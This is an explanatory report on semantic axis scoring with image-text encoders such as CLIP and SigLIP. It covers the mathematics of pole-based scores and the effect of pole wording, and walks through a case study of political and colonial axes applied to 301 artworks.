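# Measuring images and texts along axes between opposing words, and how the choice of words shapes the result

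## From rating scales to directions in an embedding space

Semantic axis scoring is a method for placing images or texts between two opposing concepts, such as "peaceful" and "violent". A researcher chooses the opposites, a machine-learning model turns them and every item in a collection into lists of numbers, and arithmetic on those lists gives each item a position between the two. Sociologists have used the method to trace ideas about class and gender through a century of books, and researchers now apply similar arithmetic to paintings and photographs. The method combines a questionnaire that psychologists devised in the 1950s with the finding, from around 2013, that the relation between two words can correspond to a direction in the space such numbers define.

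In this report, the opposing concepts are the *poles*, and the words or phrases that stand for them are the *pole terms*. The direction from one pole to the other is a *semantic axis*. The collection of images or texts is the *corpus*, and an item's position on the axis is its *score*.

### Embeddings and the angle between them

An *encoder* is a model that represents an image or a text as a list of numbers, or vector, called an *embedding*. An embedding commonly has hundreds of numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning that anyone could name. The information is in the vector as a whole, and items with related content have vectors that point in similar directions.

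Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. Multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose an encoder used only two numbers, and a photograph of a harbour had the embedding (3, 4). Its dot product with a caption at (4, 3) is 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, which is an angle of about 16 degrees. A caption at (4, −3) has a dot product of 12 − 12 = 0 with the photograph, so the two are at a right angle. A caption at (−3, −4) points the opposite way and has a cosine of −1. Doubling the photograph's vector to (6, 8) changes none of these cosines, because the cosine divides the dot product by both lengths.

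Intuition from a sheet of paper fails in one respect. In a space of 300 dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to a right angle, with cosines that typically stray only about 0.06 from zero. A cosine of 0.2 looks like nothing on paper and can be a real association in such a space. (Trained encoders do not spread their vectors evenly in all directions, so the figure of 0.06 is a guide and no more.)

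### How an encoder learns to match pictures with captions

A picture and a phrase can only have a cosine if both lie in the same space. CLIP, an encoder from OpenAI, maps them into one with two networks, one for images and one for text, that train together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes a training set of 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The researchers searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, a list that started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They first tried training the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of matching whole captions to images.

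Training runs in batches of N image-caption pairs. Matching every image with every caption gives N² combinations, of which N are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity of the correct combinations and lowers it for the other N² − N. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion incorrect combinations.

The comparison across the batch takes the form of a softmax, a formula that turns a row of numbers into shares of a whole. Write s for a cosine and t for a multiplier that the model learns, the temperature. For each image, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) depends on

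exp(t · s for its own caption) / sum of exp(t · s) over all captions in the batch

and a matching term runs from each caption across all the images. Say an image has cosines of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 with three captions, the first being its own, and t is 100, the ceiling that CLIP's training allowed. The first caption's share is about 99 percent. Now subtract 0.1 from every cosine. The shares stay exactly where they were. CLIP's training therefore controls the gaps between cosines and leaves their overall level loose, and a lone cosine of 0.25 means little until there is another to set beside it.

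SigLIP, an encoder from Google DeepMind, scores each image and caption pair without comparing it with other pairs. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) train it to classify each of the N × N pairings in a batch as a match or not. The model computes t · s + b, where b is a second learned number, the bias, and a sigmoid curve converts the result into a probability. Nearly all pairings in a batch are wrong, so training begins with t at 10 and b at −10, which gives an image and a caption at right angles a starting probability of matching of about 1 in 22,000. After training, t and b are fixed, so the probability that an image and a caption match depends only on the cosine between them. In their experiments, the sigmoid loss did clearly better than softmax when batches held fewer than about 16,000 pairs, and the gap closed as batches grew.

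CLIP and SigLIP learn their shared embedding spaces with different losses and from different data, so a semantic-axis result that appears in both is less likely to be a quirk of one. The same is not true of every pair of encoders. OpenCLIP, an open replication of CLIP, learned from two billion image-text pairs that had been filtered with OpenAI's own CLIP models. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that this ties the two closely together. Later models mostly keep CLIP's basic design. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) describes successors, including SigLIP 2, that change the data, the loss or the architecture but keep the two encoders.

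### Rating words between opposites

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, a method for measuring meaning between opposed words, and set it out in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). A respondent receives a word, such as "love", and a set of scales that each run between two opposites, such as soft and hard, warm and cold, or beautiful and ugly. *The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) describes the respondent marking one of seven spaces on each scale. A mark near either end indicates a strong association with the word at that end, while a mark near the middle indicates no clear association.

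Ratings on different scales were correlated. People tend to call soft things kind and strong things big. Osgood's group used factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlated ones, and found three that accounted for most of the variation it could explain: *evaluation* (good against bad), *potency* (strong against weak) and *activity* (active against passive). The same three appeared in many countries.

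In a recent American survey, Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston had 1,750 people rate 360 words, with about 24 people judging each word on each scale. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) analyzed the ratings in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. In their analysis, the evaluation dimension runs from "fraud" and "thief" to "graceful" and "peace", potency from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army", and activity from "chair" and "box" to "tornado" and "puppies".

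Osgood's three factors come from ratings of long, mixed lists of words, and they weaken when the subject narrows. In *Two Types of Factors in the Analysis of Semantic Differential Attitude Data*, Mayerberg and Bean (1978) had 311 students in graduate education courses rate six mathematical concepts, including algebra and statistics, on fourteen scales that were all supposed to measure evaluation. The scales split into several factors. Simple grouped with easy, lucid with clear and intelligible, and valuable with useful and important, while good–bad formed a factor by itself. In a second data set, 584 first-year students rated concepts about themselves and about studying, on five scales for each of Osgood's three factors, and the three factors did not reappear.

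Osgood's group had already warned that the meanings of scales "vary considerably with the concept being judged". So what a scale measures depends on the material as well as the label, and a corpus of paintings is much narrower than a list of everyday words.

### Directions between words

Word embeddings gave opposing words positions in a geometric space. A program such as word2vec reads a large body of text and gives each word a vector that helps to predict the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. "Doctor" and "lawyer" can be close without ever appearing in the same sentence, as long as both appear near "work" and "job".

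Differences between the vectors also carry meaning. In a famous example from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is thus roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". On a demanding test of some 20,000 such analogies, word2vec solved at most 74 percent.

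Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, used such a step as a measuring scale. "Man" minus "woman", "he" minus "she" and "him" minus "her" should each give a gender direction, with its own peculiarities. They averaged between six and ten pairs for each dimension, because the average matched people's judgements better than any one pair did. A word's position on the scale is the cosine between its vector and the averaged direction. In an embedding built from 100 billion words of Google News, softball and tennis fell on the feminine side of the gender axis, and hockey, boxing and baseball on the masculine side. Soccer lay nearly at a right angle to the axis, with no strong association either way. Class and race axes worked the same way, so one word could be placed on several axes. Opera came out as upper-class and white, and jazz as upper-class and African American.

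To check the positions, the three researchers asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, from steak to bluegrass, on scales from 0 to 100. They then correlated the average ratings with the positions in four sets of word embeddings. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.)

| Axis | Correlation with people's ratings, across four sets of embeddings |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| Class | 0.40 to 0.60 |
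| Race | 0.17 to 0.70 |

The gender result is impressive, but the others are a reason not to assume that the method works equally well for every concept. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans give one possible explanation for the weaker class result: "rich" and "poor" may not capture class as well as "man" and "woman" capture gender. The race correlation of 0.17 came from a corpus of books entirely in lower case, which reduced the usable word pairs from six to four. They suggest that this may have weakened the axis.

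Results also depended on how much people's ratings varied across items. The researchers took pairs of items that people had rated as clearly different and measured how often the Google News embedding put them in the same order. For race and first names, where ratings varied widely, it always did. For race and clothing, where people saw little difference between items, it did so for 51.8 percent of pairs, which is about chance, although the axis still gave every garment a position.

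Agreement with a survey shows that an axis tracks what people associate with a word, but those associations can be wrong. Black musicians in Detroit helped found techno, yet the embedding placed techno towards the white end of the race axis, and survey respondents rated it similarly.

Osgood's factors partly reappear in newer models. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline built 28 axes from antonym pairs, using the vectors that large language models assign to single words. Three dimensions captured 40 to 55 percent of the variation in words' positions on these axes. The first was clearly evaluation, but the second, which ran from "plain" to "spicy", looked more like vibrancy than potency. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used the models' middle layers instead, with 32 axes and all 360 words. Correlations between words' positions and human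 ratings ranged from about 0.3 to above 0.8 across axes, and evaluation was again the factor that matched best.

This seems to conflict with *The Geometry of Culture* only because the percentages have different denominators. *The Geometry of Culture* argued that meaning needs far more than three dimensions, since even the most informative direction in the Google News embedding accounted for only 3.65 percent of the variation. That is a share of all the variation in the space, including whatever separates a waiter from a waitress or Angola's currency from Iran's. The 40 to 55 percent is a share of the variation along axes that a researcher had already drawn between antonyms, and much of the difference between antonyms is whether they describe something as good or bad.

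### From words to pictures

CLIP made it possible to apply the same construction to images as well as text. To test it as a classifier, its developers passed the name of each category through the text encoder and assigned each photograph to the category whose name embedding had the highest cosine with the photograph's embedding. They describe the text encoder as supplying the weights of a classifier for images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this method reached 76.2 percent accuracy without using any of the collection's 1.28 million labelled examples.

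A semantic axis needs only two phrases, one for each pole, and it records the image's position between them instead of choosing the closer one. As in classification, text defines what is measured and images receive the scores. It is less certain that axes will work as well as classification did on ImageNet, whose categories are mostly things that a camera can record and a caption is likely to name. "Masculine" and "oppressive" are not things of that kind. The survey behind *The Geometry of Culture* tested words rather than images, in embeddings trained on running text. CLIP learned from captions, so an axis in its space reflects how people write about pictures online.

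Osgood's respondents rated words on scales that the researcher supplied. In an embedding space, the researcher still supplies the scales, but a model's geometry replaces the respondents. This removes some safeguards. When two dozen people rate the same word, the spread of their answers shows how reliable the average is, whereas an encoder returns only a single number. Respondents can also mark the middle or complain when a scale makes no sense for an item, but an encoder will score a bowl of fruit between "democratic" and "authoritarian" just as it scores a portrait of a general.

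## Computing a score from two poles

Calculating an item's score on a semantic axis takes six steps:

1. Write the terms for each pole.
2. Pass them through the text encoder to get their embeddings.
3. Normalise each embedding, which means dividing it by its length so that its new length is 1. If a pole has several terms, average their embeddings and normalise the average.
4. Subtract the embedding of the first pole, a, from the embedding of the second pole, b. The result, b − a, points from the first pole towards the second.
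5. Pass each image or text in the corpus through the encoder and normalise its embedding, x.
6. Take the dot product of x and b − a.

An item can also consist of several pictures. In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) scored 3D models of chairs, jars and other objects. They rendered each object from eight viewpoints, averaged the eight embeddings and normalised the average.

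### Two forms of the score

The six steps give the score as a difference of two cosines:

s = x · (b − a) = x · b − x · a

The dot products are cosines because x, a and b all have length 1. The other common form divides the axis by its own length first:

d = (b − a) / |b − a|

p = x · d

This score is the projection of the image onto the axis, which equals the cosine between the two. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses this form to interpret how CLIP distinguishes AI-generated images from real ones, with 168 pairs of photographic attributes such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail".

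The two forms differ only by the distance between the poles:

s = |b − a| · p

That distance follows from the cosine between the poles, since |b − a| = √(2 − 2 cos(a, b)). Poles with similar embeddings therefore yield small differences of cosines, even for an image that lies well along the axis:

| Cosine between the poles | Distance between the poles | s for an image with p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
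| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.063 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

In the earlier example of an encoder that outputs only two numbers, a photograph of a harbour at (3, 4) normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Suppose "calm sea" is at (0.96, −0.28) and "rough sea" is at (0.96, 0.28). The photograph's cosine with "rough sea" is 0.576 + 0.224 = 0.800, and its cosine with "calm sea" is 0.576 − 0.224 = 0.352. The difference, s, is 0.448. Dividing s by the distance between the poles, 0.56, gives p = 0.8. If the poles move closer together, to (0.995, −0.1) and (0.995, 0.1), the axis still points the same way and p is still 0.8, but s falls to 0.16.

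Within one axis and one encoder, the choice of form makes little difference. Dividing every score by the same number does not change the ranking of the images or the zero point. The choice matters when comparing axes, because a wider spread of s on one axis may only mean that its poles are further apart.

Poles are often close together because opposites occur in the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Words that differ only by a negating prefix are an extreme case. Bux and colleagues excluded pairs such as "comfortable" and "uncomfortable" because the two words have nearly identical text embeddings.

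Dividing by the distance makes such scores larger without making them more informative. If two poles almost coincide, the small difference between them may reflect spelling or word frequency more than meaning, and the projection scales it to the same length as a clear contrast. A study that uses p should therefore also report the distance between its poles.

### One row from the artwork study

Boisnard (2026), in *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, scored 301 artworks on several axes, one of which runs from "apolitical neutral" to "political engaged". The published table for OpenAI's CLIP includes a photograph of an African mask with the file name masque_africain_5. Its cosine is 0.15153 with "apolitical neutral" and 0.12366 with "political engaged", so

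s = 0.12366 − 0.15153 = −0.02787

The negative score means the mask is closer to "apolitical neutral". Both cosines are low, which is normal for CLIP because its image and text embeddings lie in two separate cones, as *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) illustrates.

Boisnard describes projecting images onto the axis, but this number is the plain difference of cosines. Converting it to p requires the distance between the poles. If the two phrases had a cosine of 0.8, p would be −0.044. The table's "certainty" column lists 0.02787 for the mask, which is the score without its minus sign, so it measures the size of the gap, not its reliability.

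The same two cosines can also become a number between 0 and 1. Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, put them through a softmax:

exp(x · b) / (exp(x · b) + exp(x · a))

The result depends only on s and is 0.5 when s is zero. For the mask it is 0.493. Multiplying both cosines by 100 first, the largest scale CLIP allows, changes it to 0.058. The first figure looks neutral and the second decisive, but both come from the same gap of 0.02787 between the cosines, and neither is the probability that the mask is political.

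### What subtraction removes

Each pole's embedding has a part that it shares with the other pole and a part that sets it apart. Write m for the midpoint (a + b)/2 and h for half the difference, (b − a)/2. Then b = m + h and a = m − h, and

x · b − x · a = (x · m + x · h) − (x · m − x · h) = 2 x · h

The shared part, m, drops out. In the harbour example it contributes 0.576 to both cosines and nothing to the score.

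Much of what the two poles share has little to do with the chosen words. Bux and colleagues explain that a component common to almost all text embeddings dominates the vectors of individual words. An image's cosine with a single word therefore reflects this component as well as the word's meaning. Subtracting the opposite pole cancels the component.

The shared part cancels fully only if the poles have equal lengths. In that case the midpoint is at a right angle to the axis, because (a + b) · (b − a) = |b|² − |a|² = 0. If one pole is longer, the axis still contains some of the shared part.

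This mistake is easy to make with lists of terms, because an average of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, and the more the terms differ, the shorter it gets. Suppose each pole has ten terms, with cosines between terms of 0.8 at one pole and 0.5 at the other. The averages then have lengths of 0.906 and 0.742. An image with a cosine of 0.2 to both averages should score zero. If the researcher forgets to normalise the averages, it scores 0.2 × (0.906 − 0.742), or about 0.033, towards the pole with the more uniform terms, which is more than the mask's entire score.

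Subtraction also removes any relevant meaning the poles share. Both ends of the axis from "apolitical neutral" to "political engaged" concern politics. An image with a cosine of 0.25 with each pole scores zero, and so does one with a cosine of 0.05 with each, although the first may have far more to do with politics. Publishing both cosines beside the score, as Boisnard does for the masks, lets readers tell these cases apart.

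### One term or a list

A single word has meanings and associations that the researcher does not want. "Rich" can describe a banker or a sauce. Averaging several terms keeps what they have in common and dilutes the rest.

An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, measured how much the choice of words matters for an axis from negative to positive. They took ten negative and ten positive words and built an axis from each of the 100 possible pairs. The axis from "bad" to "good" ranked a positive word above a negative one 92.4 percent of the time. The figure was only 67.2 percent for the axis from "evil" to "happy", and the average across all pairs was 78.2 percent. An axis built with all ten words at each pole scored 92.2 percent, about as well as the best single pair, and didn't require knowing in advance which pair was best.

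An and colleagues also tried expanding each single word with its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The average rose only to 80.6 percent, but the worst case improved to about 71 percent. Researchers who do this should read the resulting lists, since a word's neighbours can include its opposite. Ready-made lists can also give poor results, as poles made from the highest- and lowest-rated words in LabMT, a published sentiment lexicon, reached 67.5 percent.

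The terms in a list need not count equally. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski and colleagues considered weighting each word pair by how well it predicts people's survey ratings. Such weighting is bound to improve the match with the survey, but they judged it fragile for historical texts, where no survey is possible.

### Averaging the terms or encoding them together

When a pole is a list of words, such as "colonialism, domination, exoticism, exploitation, otherness" in the artwork study, the researcher can encode each word separately and average the results, or encode the whole list as one string. The two methods generally give different embeddings. Boisnard lists the terms but doesn't specify which method produced the scores.

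Averaging gives every term the same weight. Before the final normalisation, an image's similarity to the pole is the mean of its similarities to the terms, so a researcher can check whether a single term, such as "exoticism", accounts for a high score.

Words embedded together as a single string can clarify one another. "Order" might mean a purchase, but that meaning is unlikely next to "stability" and "harmony". Strings of keywords also resemble some of the captions that accompany pictures online. But rearranging the words can change the embedding, and each word's contribution is hard to isolate. Averaging separate word embeddings is the better default for a study whose readers will want to know which words produced the result. Where single words are too ambiguous, short phrases such as "social order" can replace them in the average.

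### Subtracting pairs or averages

A researcher with several terms at each pole can subtract them pair by pair and average the differences, or average each pole and subtract once. Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, call these methods "paired" and "pooled". With equal numbers of terms and no normalising along the way, they give exactly the same axis. For two pairs,

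½[(b₁ − a₁) + (b₂ − a₂)] = ½(b₁ + b₂) − ½(a₁ + a₂)

The results differ if the researcher normalises each difference before averaging, as Kozlowski and colleagues do in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, with ten antonym pairs for each axis. Without normalisation, a pair whose words are 1.0 apart has five times the influence of a pair whose words are 0.2 apart. Normalising weights all pairs equally, which stops one widely separated pair from dominating the axis but also gives full weight to pairs whose words barely differ.

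Pairing makes sense when every term has a natural partner, as "he" does with "she". The artwork study contrasts colonial terms such as "exploitation" with "aesthetic, decorative, formal, timeless, universal", but "timeless" is not the opposite of "exploitation". Pooling suits lists like these because it doesn't require matched terms or lists of equal length.

Stoltz and colleagues also describe applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the differences between paired terms. The direction that accounts for the most variation becomes the axis. If it accounts for only a small share, the pairs probably do not express a single contrast. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (2025) extends this idea in CLIP. It takes the differences between every two prompts in a set and finds several directions that together represent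 a concept. This is useful when a concept has more than two alternatives, but the result is no longer a scale between two poles.

### Bare adjectives or sentences

A pole term can be a bare adjective ("elegant"), a short phrase ("an elegant chair") or a full sentence. Bux and colleagues used bare adjectives for their main results. Phrases are closer to the captions that most image-text encoders learn from, and they make clear what the adjective describes. When Bux and colleagues tried phrases, agreement between encoders increased, but it also increased on irrelevant axes.

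An axis built from two sentences includes every difference between them. *Interpretable Image Quality Assessment via CLIP with Multiple Antonym-Prompt Pairs* (2023) measures sharpness with "This is a good photo because it is sharp" and "This is a bad photo because it is blurred". Its pairs for noise and brightness also begin with a good photo and a bad photo, so all three axes include the contrast between good and bad. A beautiful but blurred photograph could therefore score well on sharpness. "A sharp photo" and "a blurred photo" would isolate the intended contrast better.

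Shared wording tends to bring the two sentences' embeddings closer together. This lowers s, so switching from adjectives to sentences can shrink the scores even if the axis still measures the same thing.

### One pole or two

A simpler measure leaves out the opposite pole and uses only the image's cosine with, say, "political engaged". This can be the right choice for measuring how strongly an item relates to a topic. Stoltz and colleagues cite a study that ranked words in social media posts by their closeness to drug names such as "fentanyl", without needing opposites for those names.

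A single pole separates opposites poorly. Stoltz and colleagues point out that words for wealth lie close to an average of words for poverty, because people discuss both in terms of money. Among the fifteen African masks in Boisnard's table, masque_africain_12 has the highest cosine with both "political engaged" (0.15233) and "apolitical neutral" (0.16610). On the two-pole axis, it scores −0.01377 and ranks sixth.

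The second pole also helps clarify what the first one means. Wang and colleagues note that "a rich image" could be full of content or could show wealth. Pairing "rich" with "poor" suggests wealth, while "sparse" suggests content. They found that scores from a pair of opposite prompts matched people's ratings of image quality much better than scores from a single prompt. In the tests by Bux and colleagues, leaving out the second pole made meaningful axes much harder to distinguish from irrelevant ones.

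### Scores from different encoders

A score of 0.2 in one encoder does not mean the same as 0.2 in another, even when both use the same pole terms and the projection form, because each encoder has its own space. The six encoders that Bux and colleagues compared have between 640 and 2,048 dimensions, and random directions typically have cosines of about 0.04 in the smallest of these spaces and 0.02 in the largest.

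Encoders can also learn different multipliers in training. With a multiplier of 100, a gap of 0.02 between two captions makes one about 7.4 times as likely as the other under a softmax, compared with about 2.7 times with a multiplier of 50.

Encoders also differ in how widely they spread a corpus along an axis. In the artwork study, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.044 for OpenCLIP and 0.014 for SigLIP. A difference of 0.03 between two paintings is about two standard deviations in SigLIP but less than one in OpenCLIP. Bux and colleagues avoid this difference in scale by comparing only how encoders rank the objects. Dividing each encoder's scores by their standard deviation also puts them in comparable units, though the scaled scores then describe an item's position relative to that corpus.

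## A worked case: political and colonial axes on 301 artworks

*Ethology of Latent Spaces*, published by Philippe Boisnard in February 2026, applies the same pole terms to the same artworks in three encoders and compares the scores. Ethology is the study of animal behavior, which Boisnard extends to encoders, and "latent space" is another name for an embedding space. In Boisnard's results, the choice of encoder matters a great deal when deciding whether a painting is political. Boisnard is arguing against the artist Grégory Chatonsky's description of latent space as a commons whose politics is forever deferred. If all such spaces were undecided in the same way, the choice of encoder should make little difference.

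### The artworks and the encoders

The corpus runs from the 15th to the 20th century. Most of the works Boisnard names are European or American, including paintings by Rembrandt, Vermeer, Van Gogh, Picasso and Hopper, photographs by Larry Clark and neon pieces by the conceptual artist Joseph Kosuth. The corpus also includes fifteen pictures of African masks.

Boisnard says the corpus has 301 works, but the chart for the political axis shows 303, and the published percentages fit 303. For example, 101 works out of 303 is 33.3%, but no number of works out of 301 rounds to that percentage. Duplicates may explain the difference, since one list of results contains two files of what appears to be the same Rembrandt self-portrait, with the same score.

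The three encoders are a large version of OpenAI's CLIP, a version of OpenCLIP trained on the LAION dataset, and SigLIP. Boisnard traces many of the results to their training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, but LAION is public, and Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built it. They collected images with alt-text, the description provided for readers who cannot see the picture, from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They then filtered the pairs with OpenAI's CLIP, discarding English ones whose image and text had a cosine below 0.28. The filter removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates.

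Zhai and colleagues trained the original SigLIP only on the English pairs in WebLI, a Google dataset that is not public. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) gives WebLI's size as 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages. A tenth of SigLIP 2's training pairs came from non-English web pages, and its developers filtered the data to reduce biased associations with sensitive attributes. Results for SigLIP may therefore not carry over to SigLIP 2.

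### Brightness

Boisnard starts with simple visual properties, then moves to objects and then to ideas. The first axis measures luminance, from "deep shadow" to "bright luminosity".

In OpenAI CLIP, four of the ten works that score as brightest are neon pieces by Kosuth. *Four Colors Four Words* comes first with a score of 0.129 and *Neon* second with 0.121, although the pieces are photographed against black and the pictures are mostly dark. None of Kosuth's works is in the top ten for either of the other two encoders, and Boisnard marks his works as outliers in a plot of the correlations between encoders.

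OpenCLIP's top ten includes four paintings by Paul Signac and two by Van Gogh, one of them a sunset. In SigLIP, the brightest work is Gauguin's *Arearea*, at 0.052, followed by Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* and Rembrandt's anatomy lesson. No work appears in all three lists.

The models' results agree more at the dark end. The same picture by the Expressionist Ludwig Meidner has the lowest score in both OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP, while the Rembrandt self-portrait is lowest in SigLIP.

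### Bodies and buildings

The second axis runs from "building-landscape" to "human body-face". The share of works on the human side is 59.7% in OpenAI CLIP, 52.1% in OpenCLIP and 6.9% (21 works) in SigLIP.

Boisnard finds that SigLIP gives its highest scores on the human side, up to 0.032, to academic or naturalistic nudes by Degas, Otto Müller and Fidus. The deformed or fragmented bodies of Schiele, Bacon, Bellmer and Kirchner do not score as bodies, and no African mask is in the top ten. Vermeer's *The Wine Glass* and Hopper's *New York Movie* fall on the landscape side, although both contain people. In OpenCLIP, Bacon has four of the top ten places and an African mask ranks second, with a score of 0.176.

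Boisnard calls this a bias towards corporeal realism and thinks captions are the most likely cause. A web page showing a Kirchner nude may label it "expressionism" or "modern art" and never mention a body. An encoder trained on such captions would learn to match the picture with the name of a style. This explanation is a conjecture, because Boisnard could not inspect WebLI's captions.

### The political axis

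The political axis runs from "apolitical neutral" to "political engaged". Boisnard counts a work as politically engaged if it scores on the engaged side of zero, so the percentages depend on where zero falls within each encoder's scores.

| Encoder | Share on the political side | Highest-scoring works | Lowest-scoring works |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 33.3% | Kirchner, 0.027; Kosuth's *Neon*, 0.027; Larry Clark, 0.024 | Picasso's *Boy Leading a Horse*, −0.032; a self-portrait by Chéret, −0.031 |
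| OpenCLIP | 4% | Two Schiele works, 0.019 and 0.015; Larry Clark, 0.012 | Michelangelo, −0.146; an untitled image, −0.125 |
| SigLIP | 59.4% | Two African masks, 0.052 and 0.050; a Cubist Picasso, 0.049 | *Lichtsprayer*, −0.039; Jean Rustin, −0.038 |

SigLIP and OpenAI CLIP differ most sharply on the African masks. In SigLIP, four of the fifteen masks are among the ten highest-scoring artworks. In OpenAI CLIP, all fifteen fall on the apolitical side, with scores from −0.001 to −0.028 and an average of −0.015. The mask with the lowest score is the one used in the previous section to show how a score is calculated from two cosines.

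In Boisnard's interpretation, OpenAI CLIP links politics with the avant-garde, as museums and critics do, which would explain why Kirchner, Otto Dix and Kosuth score high. With OpenCLIP, only about a dozen works fall on the political side. Larry Clark's photographs and Schiele's nudes are prominent among them, and Boisnard thinks the works share themes of nudity, transgression and life at the margins.

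Boisnard sees in SigLIP a stereotype that non-Western art is political by nature and Western art is neutral by default. Boisnard calls this an example of *algorithmic coloniality*, a term from Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) for AI systems that reproduce ways of thinking inherited from colonialism. Boisnard again suggests captions as the cause, because Western texts often present African art through colonialism, resistance or cultural identity but describe Western art by its form and technique. SigLIP's high scores for Meidner's *Apocalypse* and for the Futurist Luigi Russolo suggest to Boisnard that the model also links breaking with artistic convention to breaking with the political order.

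People would disagree about these works too. Boisnard notes that a viewer who knows little about the early twentieth century would see war in a painting by Dix but might see a Russolo as modern art with no political meaning. The study does not examine human perception in detail. Boisnard also says there is no ground truth for how political a Vermeer should be.

### Five axes built from lists of words

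A second test uses five axes at once, to "confront and consolidate" the first results. Each pole is now a list of words:

| Axis | First pole | Second pole |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | explicit violence (war, weapons, conflicts, protest) | implicit power, social tension, alienation, oppression, inequality |
| Institution and subversion | museum, canon, heritage, masterpiece, tradition | subversion, protest, transgression, critique, resistance |
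| Aesthetic and colonial | aesthetic, decorative, formal, timeless, universal | colonialism, domination, exoticism, exploitation, otherness |
| Body and norm | ideal body, beauty, proportion, harmony, anatomy | violence, deformation, suffering, sexuality, trauma |
| Power | order, stability, harmony, balance, tradition, continuity | power, domination, oppression, control, authority, hierarchy |

Some words, such as "domination" and "harmony", occur on more than one axis. Boisnard discusses results for every axis except conflict.

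The encoders diverge most on the colonial axis, where the share of works on the colonial side is 69.6% in OpenAI CLIP, 81.8% in OpenCLIP and 9.2% in SigLIP. The gap of 72.6 percentage points between OpenCLIP and SigLIP is the largest in the study. Their order is reversed on the political axis, where SigLIP has the most works on the political side and OpenCLIP the fewest.

Boisnard suggests that SigLIP's figure may be low because WebLI contains little postcolonial criticism, or because SigLIP learned a sense of "exoticism" that does not lend itself to political readings of non-Western art. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the explanation for the masks, which relied on captions about colonialism and resistance in the same dataset. Boisnard attributes OpenCLIP's high figure to chance associations from uncurated web data. The LAION pairs did go through the CLIP filter, but that filter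 checks whether picture and text match, not whether the caption is sound art history.

On the axis from institution to subversion, most works fall on the subversive side in every encoder (74.9% in OpenAI CLIP, 72.3% in OpenCLIP and 85.8% in SigLIP). The standard deviation of the scores differs much more, from 0.013 in SigLIP to 0.030 in OpenAI CLIP and 0.070 in OpenCLIP. Boisnard concludes that SigLIP represents the vocabulary of contemporary art criticism stably, because its spread is narrow, and that OpenCLIP's associations are partly random, because its spread is wide.

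OpenAI CLIP places 87.8% of works on the violence and trauma side of the body-and-norm axis, compared with 59.7% for OpenCLIP and a lower share for SigLIP. Boisnard connects the 87.8% figure with feminist and psychoanalytic readings of the body that museums have adopted. SigLIP's scores appear to respond more to fetishistic and fragmented bodies, such as those in works by Hans Bellmer and Oda Jaune. Bellmer's bodies were among those that SigLIP did not place on the human side of the earlier axis.

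Only the power axis produces similar percentages in all three encoders, with roughly 70 to 77 percent of works on the side of order and harmony. Individual works can still fall on different sides depending on the encoder. Vermeer's *The Music Lesson*, in which a woman plays a keyboard instrument beside a man, scores −0.066 in OpenAI CLIP and −0.083 in OpenCLIP, both towards order, but 0.026 in SigLIP, towards domination. Boisnard hypothesizes that SigLIP learned from critical writing about the bourgeois home as a place where men hold power over women, and that the other two encoders' training data contained little of it.

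Averaged across all axes, the standard deviation is 0.044 for OpenCLIP, 0.024 for OpenAI CLIP and 0.014 for SigLIP. Boisnard therefore ranks OpenCLIP as the least stable of the three and SigLIP as the most coherent.

### What Boisnard concludes

Boisnard's main conclusion is that each encoder has its own *algorithmic sensitivity*, a characteristic pattern in what it makes salient. The training data and method produce this pattern without anyone intending it. A researcher who measures artworks with an encoder is therefore also measuring the encoder, and should study it before relying on it for art history.

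Political categories emerge in the same way, through a process Boisnard calls *computational latent politicization*. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) had already found that text embeddings associated "woman" with family and "man" with career because of the words that appear near them in ordinary writing. Boisnard argues that in CLIP, such associations carry over from language to images. A mask can score as political because of the captions that accompanied similar masks in training, whatever the mask itself looks like.

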